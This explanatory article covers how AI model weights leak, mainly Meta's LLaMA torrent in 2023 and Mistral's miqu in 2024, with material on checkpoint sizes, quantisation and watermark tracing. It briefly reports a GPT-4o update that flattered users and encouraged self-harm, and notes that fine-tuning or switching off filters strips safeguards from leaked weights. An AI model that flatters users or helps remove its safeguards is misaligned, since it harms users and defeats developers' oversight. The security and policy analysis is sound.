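# Accidental exposure of AI model weights and training data: the known cases and what they show

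## What model weights and training data are, and how they can get out

An AI model is accidentally exposed when a mistake in everyday work makes its weights or training data available to outsiders. Between 2023 and 2026, model files, training data or source code from Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Anthropic became available this way. Few of these cases required a skilled attacker. The usual causes were a storage link that gave access to too many files, a setting that made files public by default, a packaging mistake, or a customer who passed on their copy.

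### Weights, checkpoints and training data

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the model makes a mistake, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The final weights make up the trained model.

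A checkpoint is a file or set of files containing a model's saved weights. Developers save checkpoints during training as well as at the end, so that they do not lose the whole run if it crashes. A company therefore tends to have many nearly identical copies of a model's weights in storage.

Training data are the examples a model learns from. For the first stage, pre-training, developers collect large amounts of text, images or sound, much of it from the public internet. Later stages use smaller datasets that take more work to produce, such as answers that people have written or rated, to make the model useful and teach it to refuse certain requests.

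Someone who gets hold of a model's weights, unlike someone who gets only its training data, can use the model without paying to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that the weights embody everything that was expensive about the model: the computing, the data and the engineers' improvements. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights still needs hardware to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network. RAND put the hardware cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the holder might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

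Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, without an account or monitoring. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, and this is the main way to remove safeguards. Developers of hosted models also use separate software to filter dangerous questions and answers, which a bare checkpoint does not include. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a developer supplies these filters with the weights, users can trivially disable them.

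Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take slightly more work to remove. Researchers have tried to make them resist tampering, but according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo such protections. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch off the safeguards.

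What a holder can do with a model's weights is limited. Fine-tuning removes a refusal far more easily than it adds knowledge the model never had. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its staff fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, for biological and chemical work and for hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model still did not reach the company's "High" danger threshold in either field. The largest models also take money and skill to run and alter, which limits the risk to well-resourced groups, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). That limit may not last long, because one capable group can alter a copy and share it with everyone else.

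Training data can't be run like a model, and anyone who obtained them would have to pay to train one. RAND also notes that developers often scrape or buy their data, so they never fully controlled them. Exposed training data do reveal which sources a company used, whose personal details the data contain, and what the company paid people to write. In one case, a hacker took source code from the company behind the AI music generator Suno. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the code reportedly shows how the company scraped millions of songs, which was a sensitive matter because record labels had sued it over copyright.

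### How large the files are

The size of a checkpoint in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The table gives approximate checkpoint sizes for three models that leaked in 2023 and 2024, and the time it would take to copy each one over a connection of one gigabit per second running at full speed.

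| Number of weights | Bits per weight | File size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| 70 billion | 5 | 44 GB | 6 minutes |
| 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB | 1 hour 48 minutes |

All three would fit on a portable drive of one terabyte, though not all at once with much room to spare.

The middle row is small because of quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. Engineers usually go from 16 bits to 8 or 4. As a rule of thumb, *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) gives the memory needed as the number of weights times the bits per weight, plus some working space.

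OpenAI published enough detail about gpt-oss-120b to check this arithmetic. The model has 116.8 billion weights. About 114.7 billion of them take up 4.25 bits each, or 60.9 GB in total. If the remaining 2.1 billion take 2 bytes each, they add 4.2 GB, for a total of 65.1 GB. The model card lists the size as 60.8 GiB (1 GiB is 2^30 bytes), which is 65.3 GB. If every weight took 16 bits, the model would need about 234 GB.

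Rounding the weights usually reduces a model's quality only slightly, but the loss depends on how the engineers do it. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared several methods and found that 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5% of the original's accuracy, while results at 4 bits varied more with the method and the task. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), converting a 70-billion-weight Meta model from 16 bits to 4 cut its peak memory from 148.2 GB to 53.6 GB and lowered its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. Yet the same model scored only 65.1% at 8 bits, which suggests that a careless conversion can reduce accuracy more than one that removes more bits.

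Storing weights in fewer bits matters for leaks because it affects who can use a copy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical account of that model family, reports that the 405-billion-weight version at 16 bits does not fit on one machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Meta ran it on 16 chips across two machines. At 4 bits, the weights would shrink to about 203 GB and fit easily on one such machine. The model gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory.

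Quantisation also weakens the protection that large file sizes provide. RAND expected frontier models, the most capable of their time, to reach terabytes and keep growing, and reasoned that files this large make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That seems right for the full-size files, but a company that also keeps 4-bit versions for convenience has a second set of files that could be copied, at a quarter of the size.

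### Why nobody can recall a copy

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off a user's access, much as the owner of a leaked password can change it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, which includes monitoring use, limiting how fast people send requests, revoking access, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse, and shutting the model down. None of these controls work on a copy that someone has downloaded.

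A company that hosts a model can quickly withdraw access to it and later restore it. At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was widely available again and that selected American organisations were getting Mythos 5 back.

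Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but people could have kept using the faulty one.

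After a leak, a developer can still ask hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. It does not stop a determined user, who needs only one surviving copy. The same is true of training data. A company that discovers a password has been exposed for six months still gains a lot by changing it, but removing weights that have been exposed for that long helps only if nobody has found them yet. The company may not have good enough records to tell.

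### Four routes out

Weights can reach outsiders because the developer deliberately publishes them. Models that anyone may download in this way are called open-weight models, and gpt-oss-120b is one. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it could not revoke access or add protections after release, which is why it ran its attack tests first. Publication benefits researchers and people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

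A gated release is more cautious because the developer gives the weights only to applicants or customers it has approved. But each recipient holds a complete copy and can pass it on. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way after the company gave it to approved researchers in early 2023. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time (LLaMA and a Mistral model) had "irreversibly leaked".

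An operational lapse is a mistake in routine technical work, such as a wrong setting, link, package or access right. It involves no policy decision and requires no attacker. The largest known example in AI is the 38 terabytes of data that Microsoft researchers left exposed until 2023.

Theft requires an outsider who breaks in or an insider who takes something without authorization. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but thieves have taken closely related material. Engadget reports that the Suno hacker told reporters a worm on an employee's machine had yielded logins for the company's code and cloud accounts. An outsider often needs such logins to reach a checkpoint.

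A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training a new model on the existing model's answers. This technique, called distillation, copies behaviour without exposing the weights or any other file, so it falls outside these four routes.

How a model's weights get out affects how bad the outcome is, even when the file is the same. A developer that intends to publish a model can filter dangerous material out of the training data and test what an attacker could do with the model. A company that never planned to release it has less reason to take these precautions. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights might come with none of them, and the same is true of weights that leak by mistake.

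A real incident can involve more than one route. Suppose a company trains a medical model and licenses the weights to twenty hospitals. An engineer creates a download link that opens a whole storage account instead of one folder, because the narrower setting takes longer to configure. A technician at one of the hospitals has trouble with the download and posts the link on a public forum to ask for help. A stranger follows the link, copies the medical model, and finds a password in another folder, then uses the password to break into the company's servers and take the customer list. The company had planned to move a far more powerful, unreleased model into the same storage account the following month.

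This invented company has had a gated release, an operational lapse, a leak by a recipient and a theft, all from one link. The company exposed everything the link opened, whether or not anyone copied it. Only timing kept the powerful model from being exposed as well. The company can disable the link and change the password by the evening, but it can't recall the copies of the medical model that others now have.

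It is hard to say who was responsible for losing the model. The directors chose to give twenty copies to other people, and perhaps one would have leaked anyway. But they did not choose to open the whole account, and they had probably never heard of the setting that opened it. RAND gives one reason to think that routine engineering, as well as leaders' decisions, has a large effect on whether something dangerous gets out. Most people who work with a model need to use it, not to copy all its weights, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that does not allow copying. Building such interfaces and setting access rights is ordinary technical work. But a company's leaders have to fund that work and accept that it slows researchers down, and no access setting protects a model that they have decided to hand out.

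## Meta's LLaMA, 2023: weights given to researchers and posted online within days

LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared with outside researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta had sent the files to people it had approved, and nobody is known to have broken into its systems.

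### Why Meta shared the weights

The models came from Meta's researchers in Paris, who wanted to publish them openly. According to The New York Times (2023), the company's legal and policy teams objected that people might use the technology maliciously and that Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that open release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. But OpenAI's ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and Zuckerberg wanted to release a project quickly.

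Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, offered four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial research licence. Meta would consider applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. It said it was sharing the models because few researchers could afford to train or run large ones, which made it hard for them to study why they produce biased, toxic or false text. It restricted access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

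Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, defended this middle course in an interview with VentureBeat that spring. She said that many people would have been happy to go "totally open", but that doing so was not yet responsible.

It is unclear how carefully Meta checked the applicants. A New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in May 2023 reported that people gave Meta their email address and could download the files once the company had vetted the applicants. The New York Times later reported that the model was released to 4,000 outside researchers and that more than 100,000 requests followed soon after. The number of people who already had the files when the leak happened is not public.

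### From an emailed link to a public torrent

Applicants filled in a Google form. According to *LLaMA*, the instructions that came with Meta's code, successful applicants received an email with a signed URL, a web address containing a code that grants access to particular files. They pasted this address into a short script, which downloaded the weights.

A torrent of LLaMA appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, on 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening in India, which would be 2 March. It names the poster as "llamanon" and places the post in a long-running discussion among people who used chatbots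 for role-play.

The torrent link soon appeared on Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project there by filing a "pull request", which other visitors can read even if the owner never accepts it. Someone filed one suggesting that Meta distribute LLaMA through the torrent to save bandwidth, and attached the application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process. A second request offered another set of the weights.

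The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, found a faster way to get the weights. In an interview transcript he posted as shawwn (2023), Presser says he started the torrent, learned that it would take more than 16 hours, and began looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the leaker's download link from Meta, which still worked. The models downloaded from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, and Presser publicized the link.

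Meta closed the link within two hours, but Presser already had the files. He spent the next 90 minutes copying them to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. He published a script in the GitHub repository *llama-dl*, under the name shawwn, that downloaded all four models in less than two hours. The files totaled 235 gigabytes, about what 118 billion weights take up at two bytes each, so people got the complete models at full precision.

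### What tied a copy to its recipient

The link was the only known connection between a leaked copy and the person who had received it. Presser assumed that Meta kept a list of the links it had sent and could look up the one in the torrent. He also thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee. Both guesses are reasonable, but an intruder with access to an applicant's email could have used the same link.

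Analytics India Magazine went further, reporting that the leaked model contained a unique identifier Meta had put there to catch leakers. This may be a loose description of the link. If Meta had hidden a different mark in each person's weights, Di Ferrante's official copy should not have matched the leaked one, at least if the comparison was exact.

A download link is a poor way to trace a leaker. This one sat in a small script next to the weights, and the leaker could have deleted it without affecting the model. A watermark inside the weights would have been harder to remove. The leaker seems to have left the link in by accident, which suggests they were not thinking much about the risk of being identified.

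The link also worked for anyone who had it. Meta could have made it expire after one download, or watched for repeated downloads of the same files through one applicant's link. Fixing these weaknesses would not have stopped the leak, because the torrent was already spreading, but people would have had to wait hours for the files instead of minutes.

Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. In July 2023, three writers sued the company over the use of their books to train LLaMA. They alleged in their complaint (Kadrey, Silverman and Golden, 2023) that Meta had still not disclosed who had received the models, how it had chosen them, or what part, if any, it had played in the leak. If Meta did identify the leaker, it did not say so publicly, and other recipients had little reason to think they would be caught.

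### Takedown requests

Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. It also said it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

At the same time, Meta tried to get copies removed. Within days, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face passed on a takedown notice about one user's copy and warned others not to upload the weights. On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a copyright complaint about Presser's download script. Because other users had made more than a hundred copies of the project, GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 repositories.

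Those repositories held copies of a script for downloading the weights, which were stored elsewhere. Removing the script made LLaMA less convenient to get, but the torrent stayed up. An unofficial copy of the smallest model, *LLaMA-7b*, is still on Hugging Face, with a note that only people approved by Meta should use it. Its counter shows ten downloads in a month, presumably because better models of that size are now available.

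The complaint to GitHub also gave Meta's opponents in court something to use. Meta had asserted copyright over LLaMA, and Kadrey and colleagues argued that it could not truthfully do so, since in their view the company had built the models out of other people's books. (Presser, as it happens, had created Books3, the collection of books at the centre of their case.)

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that the weights had got out "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta should have known this would happen when it protected them so lightly.

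The senators asked nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. They wanted to know how Meta had assessed the risk of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used to keep the files from spreading, and whom it had consulted. They also asked what Meta had done since the leak, including whether it was tracking the use of LLaMA for fraud and spam on its own platforms, and whether it had changed its policy on sharing models.

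The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an online interface or run it in a restricted environment on Meta's computers. They also asked whether there was any level of size or ability at which Meta would keep a model private, how it had trained LLaMA to resist abuse, and how it generally judged risks before a release. The last two questions were about whether Meta trained its AI on the posts and personal data of people who used Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

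Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open models help outsiders find faults and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but they complained that Meta had not prepared for a foreseeable outcome. As an example, they said that when asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. LLaMA's response is unsurprising, because Meta released the model as a raw text predictor, without the further training that teaches a chatbot to refuse.

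Zuckerberg declined to comment when VentureBeat asked about the letter, though he told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the letter as an attempt to intimidate developers of open models without regulating them. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the release had not been an unacceptable risk. He said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best private models, and not dramatically bigger than the 20-billion-weight model that volunteers had already published.

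### What people expected

When news of the leak broke, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more general concern in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. He argued that nobody fully knows what such models can do, so every widely distributed model makes it more likely that someone will discover a dangerous ability in one.

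Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in the worst possible position, still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, similarly predicted that conscientious researchers would obey Meta's licence while bad actors used the leaked copy. This argument against gated releases applies to any that leak, however good the reasons for restricting access.

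Others doubted that much harm would follow. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers quoted by The Verge, pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count student cheating or AI-written spam on websites, which they did not regard as malicious. Someone who does count spam could draw a gloomier conclusion from the same facts.

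Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. He imagined a personal tutor for every child, and an assistant on each person's laptop that could read their email and deal with the phone company. He thought someone would turn LLaMA into a home version of ChatGPT within two years. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, worried that if people abused a company's good-faith attempt to share its work, companies would find it harder to release anything.

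### What people did with the weights

Users soon found ways to run LLaMA on less hardware. Biderman had named computing power as the main limit on using it, and Meta's sample code split the largest model across eight graphics chips. By 5 March, two days after the torrent appeared, one user reported running that model on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour by quantising the weights to 8 bits. The smallest model soon ran on an Nvidia graphics card made for video games, and on an ordinary computer processor at several words a second.

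The first users got rambling, repetitive text and concluded that Meta had exaggerated the model's abilities. Presser found that the default settings in Meta's code caused the problem, mainly because they included no penalty for repetition. After he changed them, he thought LLaMA came close to OpenAI's GPT-3.

The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-weight version running on a MacBook. Much of this work on home computers centered on llama.cpp, a free program for running the models on ordinary machines. In April, Justine (2023), one of its contributors, described a new way of loading the weights that shortened the wait for users. Justine told newcomers to request access from Meta. Because some users had permission, the program's popularity does not show how many people were using leaked copies.

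Stanford's Alpaca, often mentioned alongside the leak, came from the authorised release. Stanford researchers got the weights from Meta and fine-tuned a version of LLaMA to follow instructions, as ChatGPT does. They put a demonstration online and then withdrew it. One Stanford researcher had got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught, and to write in support of Adolf Hitler's views. In a private chat, the researcher compared releasing the technology to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. The team withheld its fine-tuned weights while it talked to Meta.

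In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2. According to Meta's *Llama 2*, the instructions for the new models, they were open to individuals and businesses of all sizes. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and came in both raw and fine-tuned versions. The release gave people most of what Presser had hoped for, in months rather than years. It also went against Biderman's worry, at least in Meta's case, because the company became more open after its trust was abused. Meta still required people to apply and sent them the files by signed link, but it now invited almost everyone.

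Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had been arguing for open release before LLaMA existed, on the grounds that outside developers would improve Meta's technology faster than Meta could alone. Fortune (2024) reported that the leaked models had caught on with developers, who loved that they were free, before Meta decided how to release Llama 2. That popularity may well have influenced the decision. The leak probably made LeCun's case easier to win, but its effect beyond that is hard to judge.

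### How much harm came from the leak

Little of the documented misuse can be traced to leaked copies. Alpaca's worst answers came from weights that Meta had knowingly provided. Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user, built a LLaMA chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which people prompted to produce hate speech, but he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the chatbot did not depend on the leak, and Meta had approved a user of the forum where the torrent appeared.

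There is better evidence that people used the leaked model for something much milder. The senators cited a news report that people were using it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. In the same month, Siegel (2023) warned in *‘RedPilled AI’* that language models could become a tool for radicalisation on 4chan. That is a serious concern, but the warning does not show that a leaked copy of LLaMA radicalised anyone.

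Ladish's prediction is harder to check. A fraudulent email does not show whether a model wrote it, or which one, and people who run LLaMA on their own computers leave no record with Meta. The lack of traced cases is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building open models, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. His argument is persuasive for bulk spam, which he had spent years working to block, but less so for the personalised messages Ladish had in mind, where a program that can write something different to each victim is worth paying for.

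Anyone who wanted a Meta model for fraud could also get Llama 2 by filling in a form a little over four months after the leak. Even before that, a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had released a 40-billion-weight model that Manning considered better. Manning doubted that LLaMA's release had made much difference to how fast the technology spread. On that view, the leak only gave people access a few months earlier and perhaps encouraged Meta to be more open.

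### A lapse or a decision to share

The senators' word "predictably" implies that the leak followed from the decision to share. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose each recipient independently has the same small chance *p* of leaking the files, on purpose or through carelessness. With *n* recipients, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for two invented values of *p*.

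| Recipients | If 1 in 1,000 would leak | If 1 in 10,000 would leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 33% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% |

With 4,000 recipients, Meta would almost certainly have lost control of the weights even if 999 in every 1,000 people were completely reliable. Nobody knows the value of *p*, and it must vary a lot between a professor with a reputation to protect and someone who applied out of curiosity. But most ways of making the calculation more realistic do not lower the chance of a leak much, because a single leak is enough. A research group may also put its copy on a server that a dozen students can reach, so more people may have access than Meta approved.

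The table also shows why careful handling matters. If a traceable mark and a credible threat of punishment had made each recipient ten times less likely to leak, the chance of a leak from 4,000 recipients would have fallen from 98% to 33%. That is a big improvement from fairly ordinary engineering, but the risk would still be too high for anything dangerous. To get it below 5% by deterrence alone, Meta would have had to cut each recipient's chance of leaking from one in 1,000 to less than one in 78,000. Limiting access to 50 recipients would also have brought the risk below 5%, even if each still had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking.

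Weights shared on request do not always leak. Meta had earlier offered researchers OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, in much the same way, and it had not leaked by the time LLaMA did. Part of the reason may be that few people could use it. At 16 bits per weight it took up 350 gigabytes and needed a rack of expensive chips, whereas the smaller LLaMA models could run at home and reportedly performed better for their size. The chance of a leak depends on demand for the files as well as on how many people have them.

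The weights got out mainly because Meta decided to give complete copies to many people it barely knew, and one of them, or someone with access to their link, chose to post the files. Meta's operational lapse was leaving the link open too long and letting it work for strangers, which sped up a leak that was already under way. The link led only to LLaMA's files, so the rest of Meta's storage was not exposed.

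Meta could instead have restricted access to LLaMA, an option the senators raised in their question. The Decoder contrasted Meta's approach with that of OpenAI, which offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through its own interfaces. Researchers who used LLaMA that way could not have posted the weights, but they also could not have freely altered the model or examined its internals on their own machines, unless Meta had built special tools and paid for the computing. Meta's stated reason for sharing LLaMA was to make that kind of research possible.

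## The 2024 leaks of Mistral's miqu and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B

In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted miqu, a model Mistral had shared for early testing. The chief executive of Mistral, a Paris start-up known for publishing its weights, confirmed the leak within days. In July, copies of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, spread online about a day before Meta published it, reportedly because someone had left a repository public. There is much less evidence about how this leak happened than about the first.

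### An unexplained model on Hugging Face

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan that day.

The uploader, miqudev, offered three quantised versions of *miqu-1-70b*, labelled 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit, which took up 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. For a model with about 69 billion weights, that is roughly 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. These figures exceed the labels because the format keeps some weights at higher precision and stores the numbers needed to scale the rounded values back. The upload did not include a 16-bit version, which would have been about 138 gigabytes.

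The upload did not identify who had trained the model, so users looked for clues. The page specified Mistral's prompt format, the markers that separate a user's instructions from the model's answers. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

In a discussion that mrfakename opened on miqu's page, several people guessed that the model was Mistral Medium, whose weights Mistral had kept private. Others had heard that it was a "frankenmerge", a model assembled from the layers of existing ones. Another user thought someone had trained it on Mistral Medium's answers, which would have explained the similar style without a leak. That user also thought it consisted of several smaller networks with a router to choose between them, but someone else pointed out that the files contained no router.

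One user came quite close by suggesting that miqu was an early Mistral model built on Meta's Llama design, perhaps for a quick presentation to investors. Another theory was that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. This was somewhat plausible because the company had released Mixtral, its best open-weight model, by posting a torrent.

### What Mistral confirmed

By 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He wrote that the model was an old one and that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked.

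Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had full use of its computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The main training finished in late September 2023, on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first public model. The retrained model was about four months old when it leaked.

He also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which seems slightly inconsistent with giving it to a few selected customers. Perhaps the company gave it to a small number of firms without restricting what they did with it. The number of people who had access is not public, so we cannot judge how surprising the leak was.

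Mensch did not explain why the customer needed the weights when Mistral could have offered the model through its own servers. Businesses that handle medical or financial records often prefer to run a model on their own computers so that they don't have to send the data to another company. Whoever installs the files there can usually copy them. Mistral limited what it could lose by giving out an old model at reduced precision, whether or not security was the reason.

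Smol AI's *miqu-1-70b*, a digest of online discussion, said miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", although Mensch did not mention Mistral Medium in his statement. The two models' outputs were similar in style, but that could also have happened if Mistral trained both on similar data.

### How good miqu was

Much of the excitement about miqu came from its score on EQ-Bench, which asks a model to read a dialogue and predict how strongly a character feels various emotions. On 30 January a user called N8 Programs ran the 4-bit version locally and got a score of 83.5, higher than any other model except OpenAI's GPT-4. In a post that appears in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024), N8 Programs added that EQ-Bench scores correlate closely (0.97) with scores on MMLU, an exam in dozens of subjects.

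The same day, a user called 152334H published a 16-bit version rebuilt from the 5-bit file. The hosting company Featherless's page on this version, *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), gives its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combined several tests. The version's Hugging Face page lists results for individual tests.

Rebuilding the file this way can't restore the detail that rounding removed, but it lets people fine-tune the model with common tools, which work with 16-bit files. A week later, a group called Shinoji Research had fine-tuned the rebuilt version into a new model, Senku. According to Featherless' *ShinojiResearch/Senku-70B-Full* (2024), Senku was the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 on EQ-Bench.

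| Version | Test | Score | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked 4-bit file | EQ-Bench | 83.5 | 30 January 2024 | TechBriefly |
| Leaked model, version not given | MMLU | 74 | Undated | Smol AI |
| Rebuilt 16-bit file | Open LLM Leaderboard average | 76.59 | File published 30 January 2024 | Featherless |
| Rebuilt 16-bit file | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.7 | File published 30 January 2024 | Hugging Face |
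| Rebuilt 16-bit file | Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 85.32 | File published 30 January 2024 | Hugging Face |
| Senku, fine-tuned from the rebuilt file | EQ-Bench | 85.09 | Model published 6 February 2024 | Featherless |

These figures do not show that miqu was nearly as capable as GPT-4. Even when two tests correlate highly across many models, one model can do much better on one test than on the other, and miqu seems to have done so. OpenAI had reported an MMLU score of 86.4 for GPT-4 in March 2023, well above miqu's 74. EQ-Bench was also small, with only 60 questions in the version its creators first described. Smol AI reported that Mensch had confirmed the scores, but he confirmed only where the model came from in the statement he posted.

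Miqu compared better with Mistral's own models. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it matched or beat Mixtral in most early tests and beat Mistral Medium in some. It was probably about as good as the best open-weight models of the time. If miqu was the Mistral model RAND meant, this may be why RAND wrote that "arguably" two of the most capable models had leaked.

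### A request for attribution

Mensch proposed an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to the model's description on the leaker's Hugging Face page. The version history of miqudev's repository includes the edit. Normally only a repository's owner can accept such a change, so the leaker seems to have accepted it.

In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion attached to the edit, one user called it the funniest pull request of all time. Some users asked Mensch to release the full-precision model, now that a smaller version was out. Another user was furious with them and argued that the model was stolen, that an early-access model might have serious faults, and that if Mistral had decided not to release it, it presumably had a reason.

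Mistral apparently did not try to have the miqu files removed. Removing them would have been difficult anyway. When someone asked for their removal in a Hugging Face discussion titled "Ethical issue(s)", others promised to upload the model again or share it by torrent. The original files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025.

Mensch's approach did Mistral little harm and probably earned it some goodwill, but it also gave employees of other customers less reason to worry about the consequences of leaking a model. There is no public sign that Mistral sued the customer or ended its contract, though it may have done either privately.

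People treated the leaked weights much like an ordinary open-weight release. The rebuilt version's page carries a licence called "NOMERGE", and Shinoji Research released Senku under a licence that waives all copyright. It is doubtful that either publisher had any rights to license, since the weights came from Meta by way of Mistral. Another user, wolfram, soon released *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a larger model made by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of themselves. This made it a frankenmerge, which some people had wrongly called miqu itself. Wolfram's model was still available in August 2026.

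### How a watermark can trace a copy

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model. To trace a leak, the developer must give each recipient a different mark. Twelve bits are enough to distinguish 4,096 recipients, more than the 4,000 researchers who reportedly received LLaMA.

Mistral has not described its method, but in a simple one, the developer would pick a million of the model's weights and write a secret list of pluses and minuses for each customer. It would then move each chosen weight up or down by a tiny amount, ε, according to that customer's list. The changes would be too small to affect the model's answers noticeably.

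If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the +1 or −1 on a customer's list, and adds up the results. For the customer whose copy leaked, every change matches the list, so the total is 1,000,000ε. For any other customer, about half the changes match, so the results nearly cancel out and the total is typically about 1,000ε above or below zero.

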